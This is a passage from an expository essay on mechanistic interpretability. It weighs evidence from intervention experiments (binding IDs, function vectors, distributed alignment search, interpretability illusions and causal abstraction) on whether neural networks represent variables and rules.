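Li and Webb then varied the training data. In one experiment they tied words to roles, so that "cup", for example, might appear only as an A and "hat" only as a B. A network can then recognise "cup hat cup" as ABA from the last word, without comparing it with the others. The flip rate was 98% when no words were tied to a role and nearly zero when every word was. All the networks scored close to 100% on ordinary test prompts, so the difference could not be seen from those scores.

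Networks trained on 100 words, each always used in the same role (A or B), failed when those roles were swapped. Networks with larger vocabularies passed this test even when every word had kept a single role in training, presumably because comparing words is easier than memorising thousands of roles.

In this experiment, Li and Webb measured the flip rates on prompts with reversed roles, so the near-zero rate and the near-perfect accuracy come from different prompts. A low flip rate shows only that the network doesn't use this particular difference between A and B in the expected way, and the network could still have a general mechanism.

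More variety in the data generally raised the flip rate. With two rules, the rate was 0% for a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% for 100 words and close to 100% for 500 or more. With a vocabulary of 100 words, training on ten rules instead of two raised it from 5% to 95%. The ten rules were also longer, with patterns such as ABCBA, which may account for part of that rise.

These flip rates are from when each network first reached 95% accuracy. When Li and Webb kept training the networks with small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply, long after the answers had become correct. This resembles the delayed generalisation in Nanda and colleagues' networks, except that here the networks could handle new prompts before the change. With a 50-word vocabulary, a much smaller transformer, with two layers instead of 12, had a flip rate of 96% when it first reached 95% accuracy, compared with 0% for the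 larger one at the same accuracy. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

Li and Webb's transformers shared only the first of Llama's three stages and had no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. The activations at the end of the prompt held the last two words in separate subspaces, one for A and one for B. Later layers then rotated these subspaces, depending on the rule, until the right word was in the subspace that determines the output. Probes trained on one rule and tested on the other support this account, because they tracked which word was the A in the first five layers and which word was the right answer in the last five. The evidence for the rotation is weaker than the evidence for the roles, because Li and Webb didn't change the rotation to see whether the answer changed with it.

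### A network without attention

Li and Webb's result for a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention heads, bears most directly on Marcus. They gave the perceptron all the words of a prompt at once. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Three transformers modified to remove features that seem useful for symbols still had flip rates between about 90% and 100%.

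This is consistent with Marcus's argument about training independence as he stated it. In his networks, each digit or word had its own unit with its own weights, and nothing the network learned at one unit carried over to another. Li and Webb's perceptron instead used a single table to turn each word into 64 numbers at every position in the prompt, and used the same table to produce its answer. Every word that appeared in the first position therefore helped train that position's weights, and a word's 64 numbers were trained wherever the word appeared.

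This makes a large difference to what such a network can learn. Even when training had tied each of the 10,000 words to a role, the perceptron got the reversed prompts right, so it could use words in roles they had never had. Marcus's copying network could not generalise in a similar way to its last digit, even after being trained on that digit in another task. His argument therefore explains why some multilayer networks fail, but it is not a good reason to expect all networks trained by backpropagation to do so.

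He could still object that the perceptron doesn't treat all values alike. With 10,000 words spread over 64 numbers, a word in an unfamiliar role may closely resemble many words that have had that role, so it could count as inside the training space. The results for small vocabularies support him, since the perceptron's accuracy on reversed prompts fell as more words were tied to roles when the vocabulary had 100 words. Every reversed word had also appeared somewhere in training, whereas the infants in his experiment were tested on syllables they had not heard earlier in it.

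### Tags that bind names to countries

A role such as A or B shows how words in a pattern are related. Language models also have to keep track of which facts belong to which person. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used prompts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. The model can't have learned these pairings in training, so it has to hold them in its activations.

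They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same tag, which they call a *binding ID*, by adding a vector:

activation at a name = vector for the name + name tag k
activation at a country = vector for the country + country tag k

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Smolensky's tensor products needed multiplication, but addition is enough for a transformer because it keeps separate activations for each word and never adds all the tagged words together.

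If this is right, swapping the tags on the two countries should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over 500 prompts, then added it to one country's activation and subtracted it from the other's. They measured how often LLaMA-30B still preferred the original answer:

| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
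|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the names | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

The measure only compares the two possible answers, so a model choosing at random would score about 50%. Scores near zero mean the model had paired the names and countries the other way round. Swapping both sets of tags restores the original pairs, and the model's answers went back to normal. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

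The tags also transferred between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in a prompt about capitals with tags they had measured on questions about coloured shapes, and the model was 71% accurate. Random vectors gave 31%, close to the one third expected from guessing among three pairs. The model struggled to tell apart tags that were close together, but tags further apart worked reliably, including ones the researchers had made by combining others.

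A binding ID resembles the label on a variable, and the country's activation resembles the variable's contents, since either can change while the other stays the same. The rule that uses these IDs is "give the answer that has the same binding ID as the person in the question". If the model implements this rule, it does so in weights that these experiments didn't examine.

Models also bind things together in other ways. Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used another method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten binding tasks, reports that retrieval based on the order of the pairs becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list. The models also used two other mechanisms, which gave sharper signals. Li and Webb's own networks had a flip rate of 100% on a similar binding task. The rate fell to 44% when each word appeared in training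 only as a name or only as an attribute, which is about what a network could get by picking one of the two attributes at random.

### Vectors that carry a task

Language models can often work out a task from a few examples. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", they are likely to continue with "slow". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a state that represents the task itself (here, giving opposites) separately from the words.

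They first recorded each attention head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and patched in one head's average output at a time. The heads that did most to restore the right answer were mostly the same across tasks. For GPT-J, they took the top ten heads, summed their average outputs for a task and called the result a *function vector*.

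Adding this vector to the activations of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the model, was often enough to make the model perform the task. The team averaged the results over six tasks, such as giving opposites, plurals and French translations:

| Model | No examples | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
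| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only words for which the model gave the right answer after ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector can trigger. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

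Adding the vector in late layers has little effect, which suggests that the layers after it have to respond to it for the model to do the task. The vector also carries more information than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues replaced the vector for opposites with one that favoured the same top 100 words, accuracy dropped from 48.2% to 4.8%.

A function vector is the closest thing in these experiments to a stored rule. Changing it makes a language model translate a word instead of giving its opposite, whatever the word is, much as changing the first digit of 120 made the toy computer subtract. But that digit only selected an operation already built into the machine. The function vector also seems to select an operation the model's weights can already perform, and nobody has shown that it contains the steps.

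This is relevant to Hadley's argument about people who follow a new instruction immediately, because it shows that a network can receive a task as a pattern of activation while its weights stay fixed. But the evidence is strongest for familiar tasks such as giving plurals, and a vector that selects an ability the model already has does not amount to a new rule.

For a new rule, its parts would probably have to combine. Todd and colleagues tried making the vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list" from three others:

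last capital = last item + first capital − first item

Here "last item" and "first item" are the vectors for copying an item from a list, and "first capital" is the vector for giving the first country's capital. The combined vector worked 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from examples of the task and 32% for giving the model ten examples. But the same method scored only 7% for opposites and 6% for French translation, so the parts of a function vector do not combine reliably.

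Yang and colleagues found that the heads that produce function vectors are largely the same as the symbolic induction heads, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two scores. The correlation with ordinary *induction heads*, which find an earlier copy of the current word and predict whatever followed it, was only 0.13. So on the pattern task, the function vector may be the prediction "an A comes next", which specifies a role for the next word. The retrieval heads would then find the word itself.

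### Counts that keep changing

Numbers are a natural test for variables because a count has to take many values, and each step treats every value the same way. Suppose a network reads a row of marks and then must produce the same number of dashes. A simple program would add one to a count for every mark, subtract one for every dash and stop at zero.

In *Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks That Count*, Grant, Wu and colleagues (2024) intervened on the states of recurrent networks and found that the networks develop states that behave like number symbols. These states kept changing during further training, even after the networks were solving the task consistently. The paper compares this with findings that children learn to count gradually. Unlike a variable in a computer program, which either holds 5 or doesn't, a network's state can resemble a variable that holds 5 to varying degrees.

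Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) later showed in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* that transformers with few layers solve such tasks by working from the earlier marks again at each step, instead of keeping a running count. A recurrent network updates one state as it reads, so it can turn 5 into 6 when another mark arrives. But a transformer can pass an updated count from one position to the next only by using another layer, so a shallow one runs out of layers after a few marks.

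The recurrent networks therefore have something like a variable, though a graded one, while the shallow transformers have no state that serves as the running count. Neither finding shows a stored rule. In the recurrent networks, the instruction to add one for each mark would have to be in the weights that update the state, so it would be at most a tacit rule.

### Whether to call these mechanisms symbolic

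According to Marcus, a system that learns and uses rules over variables must be able to distinguish variables from their values, represent relations between variables, bind values to variables, apply operations to arbitrary values, and extract such relations from examples. Llama3-70B arguably does all five on the ABA and ABB task. Its attention heads respond mainly to a word's role in two of the stages and to the word itself in the third, it fills the roles with random words, and it infers which pattern applies from two examples.

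In the binding experiments, a model that can represent Alice in Paris and Bob in Bangkok can also represent Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, a property that Fodor and Pylyshyn particularly wanted. Swapping the tags is enough to get from one to the other. Yang and colleagues take their results as support for the view that abstract reasoning needs some kind of symbol processing, but as evidence against the view that this processing has to be built in. Li and Webb's perceptron strengthens the second point, since hardly anything in its design favours symbols.

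The case against symbols in these models depends partly on how strictly one defines a symbol. The marks for A and B denote something, which is enough for Vera and Simon, but Touretzky and Pomerleau also require symbols to combine. ABA and ABB are very short patterns with no nested structure, and the function vectors combined well for only some tasks. So there is good evidence for variables in these models, but not much for the complex symbol structures of a classical architecture.

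The remaining traces of particular words are a less serious objection. The weights that recovered "John" from an imperfect tensor product also recovered a trace of "Mary", but they still embodied a rule. The traces matter only if they change the answers. If Llama tended to fail with certain words, an experimenter could remove the traces and check whether it did better on those words.

A more basic doubt is whether the marks stand for roles or only for positions. Yang and colleagues suppose that a symbol abstraction head retrieves the position of the matching word. In their prompts, A always fills the first position of an example, so the mark they call "A" could just mean "the same as the first word". A variable in a computer could also be described as only a place in memory, but it keeps its identity when its contents move. These prompts can't test for that, because a word's role is always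 tied to its position. An experimenter could separate the two by putting an extra word at the start of some examples, so that A is sometimes first and sometimes second. If a mark copied from one kind of example into the other still led the model to the right word, it would stand for the role and not the position.

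## What a successful intervention leaves undecided

When Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of certain attention heads from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt, Llama3-70B shifted towards the answer that the ABB rule requires. This shows that changing those outputs can shift the model's answer, but not that the model normally uses them to follow the rule. The change might work through connections that play no part in ordinary runs. If a researcher finds the state by searching, the search might be flexible enough to find one in any network. Another rule might also predict the same answers. If a change has no effect, the model might still use that state in ordinary runs, because a spare mechanism may have made up for the change.

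### A direction that works by accident

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network whose output always equals its input, x. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x
h₂ = 0
h₃ = x
output = 2h₂ + h₃

The input reaches the output only through h₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it *causally disconnected*. The second unit could change the output but is always zero, so they call it *dormant*.

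For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying only h₁ or only h₂ from the source leaves the output at 1. But distributed alignment search (DAS) can choose a direction that mixes units, such as the one halfway between h₁ and h₂. Swapping along that direction raises both units by 2, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, as copying h₃ would. The halfway direction varies with the input only because of h₁, and it affects the output only because of h₂.

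A transformer's MLP layers have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the layer's dimensions have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model reads that Mary and John went somewhere together and that John then gave something away. The model has to name the recipient, "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of the mechanism. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal where the repeated name first appeared, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads and seemed to contribute very little.

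The researchers used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They swapped the activation components along each direction between prompts that gave the two names in opposite orders, and measured how far the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name took the lead.

| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
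|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three swaps had similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers. Swapping the whole MLP even increased the right name's lead slightly. The researchers also found a direction that worked after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require the layer to have learned anything about names.

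Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL have nearly the same effect, across a range of layers, as an intervention along a single direction. That intervention hardly worked once they removed the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect on the model's output by itself. An edit can therefore insert a new fact through a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the old one. This helps to explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not located them.

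### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, pointing out that removing the disconnected part can make even a genuine direction look illusory. In the tiny network, raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the h₃ direction counts as disconnected. Swapping along only the remaining part gives 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the halfway direction, so the genuine direction does worse on this test than the accidental one.

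Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining direction to length 1, which Wu and colleagues expected to make the problem worse. In this network, rescaling does the opposite, and both swaps give 5 again. The network has a single output, and only one direction in the hidden layer affects it, so both directions become the same once the disconnected part is removed. With or without rescaling, the test can't pick out h₃. The test is more useful in a real MLP, which has hundreds of outputs.

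Wu and colleagues also argued that the swap reveals something true about the network. The tiny network could be described as computing x − x + x, where the halfway direction contributes x, the direction at right angles to it (h₁ minus h₂) contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x. The first two contributions always cancel in ordinary runs, and the swap changes one without the other. Makelov and colleagues accept that in the tiny network the difference between a faithful direction and an illusory one depends on the choice of axes. They think a similar description of GPT-2 is implausible, because almost every MLP between two communicating heads would need strong contributions that cancel almost exactly.

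The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. The MLP swap changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues treat as a failure to find anything. They object that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the right name's lead without changing the answer. But the right name's average lead in GPT-2 on this task corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1. Cutting that lead by 46.7% would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a large change from a layer that normally contributes so little.

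Makelov and colleagues have the better argument if the question is whether a state guides ordinary behaviour. Such a state has to carry the difference between two inputs through to the output when nobody intervenes, and the result of swapping the whole MLP suggests that this layer doesn't. Wu and colleagues have the stronger case on the experiments on facts, where Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for every pair of facts. A direction learned only to make the model return the source's answer for one pair is not evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

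### States the network never reaches

The swap that produced (3, 2, 1) put the tiny network into a state that no input produces, since h₂ is otherwise always zero. Grant and colleagues found that this is common. They examined three popular kinds of intervention, including the averaged difference vectors that Feng and Steinhardt used to swap binding tags. All three moved a network's activations away from those it has in ordinary runs.

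Many such departures are harmless. In the network that adds three digits in two steps, setting h₁ to 9 for the input 1, 2 and 3 leaves the hidden units at (9, 6, 3). No input produces this combination, because h₂ is always the total and would have to be 12, but h₂ doesn't affect the network's output.

Grant and colleagues also give an example of a harmful departure. A layer has four activations, which take these values for inputs of two classes:

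| Class | Activations |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The next layer has three units, and the network answers "A" if any of them is on. One of these units adds the first two activations, subtracts the other two, and switches on if the result is above zero. It is off for all four states in the table.

To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and switches on, while the other two stay off. The network outputs "A", as the researcher predicted, but only because of a unit that is never on for a real A.

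Li and Webb also used averaged differences to get their flip rates, so even a rate near 100% doesn't rule out this kind of accident. Feng and Steinhardt's control with random vectors shows that their result depended on a particular direction, but it doesn't show that the model then produced its answer in the usual way.

The same state can also produce a wrong answer when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended their example with a third class, C, and an extra input for context. An ordinary state produces "C" only when the context value is above 1, but the altered state produced it at any value above 0.75. Tests limited to values below 0.75 would miss this error.

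Their proposed remedy adds a penalty to DAS. Suppose a swap in the three-digit network should leave a + b at 9 and c at 3. The researcher collects ordinary runs in which the variables have those values, such as 4, 5, 3 and 2, 7, 3, and averages their activations. DAS then has to minimise

total loss = error in the predicted answers + ε × distance from the average

where ε sets how much the distance counts. In a test on a language model with seven billion parameters, small values of ε brought the altered states closer to ordinary ones without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In an artificial task, Grant and colleagues trained alignments on some classes and tested them on others. Those trained with a version of the penalty did better than those trained on answers alone.

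The paper describes this as a first step. The penalty reduces harmless departures along with harmful ones, and a small departure may still switch on an unused pathway. The paper also offers no general method for telling which departures are harmful, because that depends on what the researcher is claiming.

### One network, two descriptions

Keeping to ordinary states would not be enough anyway. The network that adds three digits in one step outputs h₂ and ignores h₁. For an input with a + b = 9 and c = 3, its hidden units are (9, 12, 3), and it outputs 12. Now suppose a researcher describes this network with two new variables:

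S = h₁
T = h₂ − h₁
output = S + T

Under this description, setting S to 9 while keeping T at 3 means raising h₁ to 9 and h₂ to 12. The output is then 12, as the two-step algorithm predicts, and every other swap also gives the predicted output. The network passes the whole test without leaving its ordinary states, even though h₁ alone has no effect on the output.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) call this sort of redescription a *translation* in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Their example is a circuit that compares two pairs of inputs. One version computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Another computes the answer from all four inputs at once and copies it to the output. It also has a separate part that records whether the first pair matches but affects nothing. The second version translates exactly into the first, with every intervention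 on one corresponding to an intervention on the other. So a researcher can't say which steps a system goes through until she has specified what counts as changing one variable and leaving the others alone.

### Any algorithm in any network

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If a researcher may use any reversible map instead of the rotations that DAS uses, she can align any algorithm for a task with any network that performs the task, under these conditions:

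- It is possible to list all the inputs, as with pieces of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The reason is roughly that every input has its own activations, so the map can assign those activations the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. A swap then creates a combination of values that may not belong to any input. The map can send that combination to any activations, so the researcher chooses ones that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The map itself then produces the algorithm's behaviour, much as a table of stored answers would.

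A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone would find one, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They first tested networks on deciding whether two pairs of objects are related in the same way. With rotations, the IIA fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network. With a more flexible map, it stayed close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network held its variables. The most flexible map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

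They then tried the task with Mary and John on the Pythia family of language models. Their algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks one. A flexible map aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size they tested. It also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

Limiting the map to rotations avoids this, but it assumes that networks store variables along separate directions. The smallest recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied stored items at different magnitudes instead. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because a strict map may miss a real variable and a flexible one may create a variable that isn't there. They compare it with the older debate about how powerful a probe should be.

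### Whether everything computes everything

Philosophers met a similar problem with ordinary computers. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system carries out a computation if someone can map its states onto the computation's states so that the transitions match. This condition is far too easy to meet, which is how Searle could claim that the molecules in a wall run a word processor. David Chalmers answered such triviality arguments by also requiring the system to have separate parts that match the parts of the computation's state. These parts must affect one another as the computation specifies, including in situations that never come up.

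Geiger and colleagues develop this answer with causal abstraction, which defines precisely what it means for the effects to match. Chalmers's requirement excludes Searle's wall, but it doesn't by itself exclude Sutter and colleagues' maps, because those maps do predict the effects of interventions. Geiger and colleagues recognise that the question of which maps to allow remains open, and that lax rules would let researchers find too many representations in a system. They argue that the best way to approach this question is through generalisation and prediction.

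Testing a map on new cases seems the right way to find out whether it works like a lookup table, because a table needs an entry for each case and its old entries don't help with new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on different names, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low. They also report that their maps did generalise to new examples of the same kind, so the usual test on held-back data is not strict enough.

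### More than one rule can pass

Even a strict map may not rule out other explanations. Sun and Toneva cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), in which Maxime Méloux and colleagues found that one circuit inside a network can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

A network with two hidden units shows how this happens. It has to say whether exactly one of p and q is true:

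| p | q | Unit u (at least one is true) | Unit w (both are true) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | off | off | no |
| true | false | on | off | yes |
| false | true | on | off | yes |
| true | true | on | on | no |

The rule for the output could be "u is on and w is off" or "u and w differ". These rules disagree only when u is off and w is on, which never happens in ordinary runs. A researcher can create that state by taking u from the first row and w from the last, and if the network outputs "no", she can reject the second rule. So researchers sometimes need an unnatural state to tell two mechanisms apart. Here the researcher is testing how the output unit combines its inputs, and the result doesn't depend on whether that state ever arises naturally.

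Other alternatives differ only in wording. Someone could take u being off to mean "neither is true" and restate the rule to match. No experiment would distinguish the two versions, because they make the same claims about the network.

Sun and Toneva propose a way to say when two explanations amount to the same one. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate equivalence by comparing two trained networks without first deciding what rule either follows:

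1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour.
2. Check whether each network's activations are more like those of its own variant than like those of the other network. Activations count as alike if a linear map can turn one set into the other.
3. Repeat this many times, and let p be the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant was closer.

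Their score is

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

If each network is always closer to its own variants, p is 1 and the score is 0. If the other network is closer half the time, p is 0.5 and the score is 1, because the comparison does not distinguish the two networks.

The test used the six programs for checking a list of ten numbers, with 100 variants of each. The four programs that sort the list had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, compared with 0.01 between the sorting programs and those that count. On the task with Mary and John, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits.

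The method could save a lot of work, since a researcher could study a small model and apply what she learns to a larger one. But it can't be used to identify which rule the two models share. It also depends on having correctly identified the parts that don't matter, which requires the kind of intervention already in doubt. And whether the models share a rule depends on the level of description, as with the clock and pizza procedures for modular addition.

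### Spare mechanisms

The problems so far make a state look more important than it is, but a backup mechanism can make it look less important by taking over when the state is removed. Changing the state instead of removing it can then reveal its role. Suppose the adding machine with the counting wheel also has a spare wheel that engages only when the main one jams. A mechanic who jams the main wheel still gets 100 correct answers and may conclude that the main wheel does nothing. If he instead files it so that it skips from 7 to 9, the spare never engages, and 44 answers come out wrong.

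Language models contain mechanisms like this. Makelov and colleagues cite work by Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that later components that do little in ordinary runs can compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. Wang and colleagues' account of the task with Mary and John includes "backup name movers", heads that behave somewhat like the ones that normally copy the name.

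A backup might also respond to a changed value, as Makelov and colleagues note, so swapping a state does not fully solve the problem. A researcher who knows where the backup is can hold it at its usual activation while she removes the main part, just as holding the third unit off in the fan network revealed the effect of the second. If she doesn't know where it is, she can conclude from a result of "no effect" only that the network can work without the part. This is why Aswal and colleagues did not rely on removal alone when they tested latent thoughts.

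A backup mechanism also complicates the claim that one mechanism embodies a rule. The machine with two wheels has two mechanisms for addition, but it uses only one of them for any given sum.

### Evidence that narrows the gaps

Restricting the map to rotations excludes the misleading description of the one-step network. No direction or plane in the network's three hidden units passes every swap for a + b, because the description requires reading one unit and changing two. But the restriction doesn't exclude Makelov and colleagues' halfway direction, which DAS can still choose. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network, as the developers of DAS did, shows how much of a score comes from the search alone.

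Testing on unfamiliar inputs exposes maps that have memorised their cases, as the test with new names did, but it doesn't expose dormant pathways. When Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns, the MLP direction still had its effect. To detect a dormant pathway, a researcher has to examine what the component does in ordinary runs or swap the whole component. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it, so a signal is less likely to bypass the search.

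A network's mistakes are especially informative because researchers can observe them without intervening, so they can't come from a pathway that only an intervention activates. Suppose a network that adds three digits treats 7 + 8 as 14. If it adds the first two digits and then the third, its answer should be one too low for all ten inputs that begin with 7 and 8. A network that stored each total separately would be unlikely to make ten matching mistakes. The pizza procedure passed a test of this kind by correctly predicting which sums the fixed-attention network would do worse on. But an accurate network makes few errors, so a researcher may have to examine its confidence or test it on inputs harder than those in its training.

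A network's training history provides another kind of evidence. If training produced the mechanism, it shouldn't be present in the random weights the network started with. Li and Webb changed the training data, which altered how much their networks relied on roles. The networks developed different mechanisms through ordinary training, but measuring the difference still required an intervention.

Timing can be hard to interpret, because a mechanism may appear before the behaviour it explains, as it did in Nanda and colleagues' network, but it still helps to expose maps that are too flexible. The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested began to learn the task with Mary and John after about 3,000 training steps. Their most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the first step, while the score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. They were inclined to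 trust rotations more for this reason, though they could not justify the preference formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a restricted map can supply part of the solution itself.
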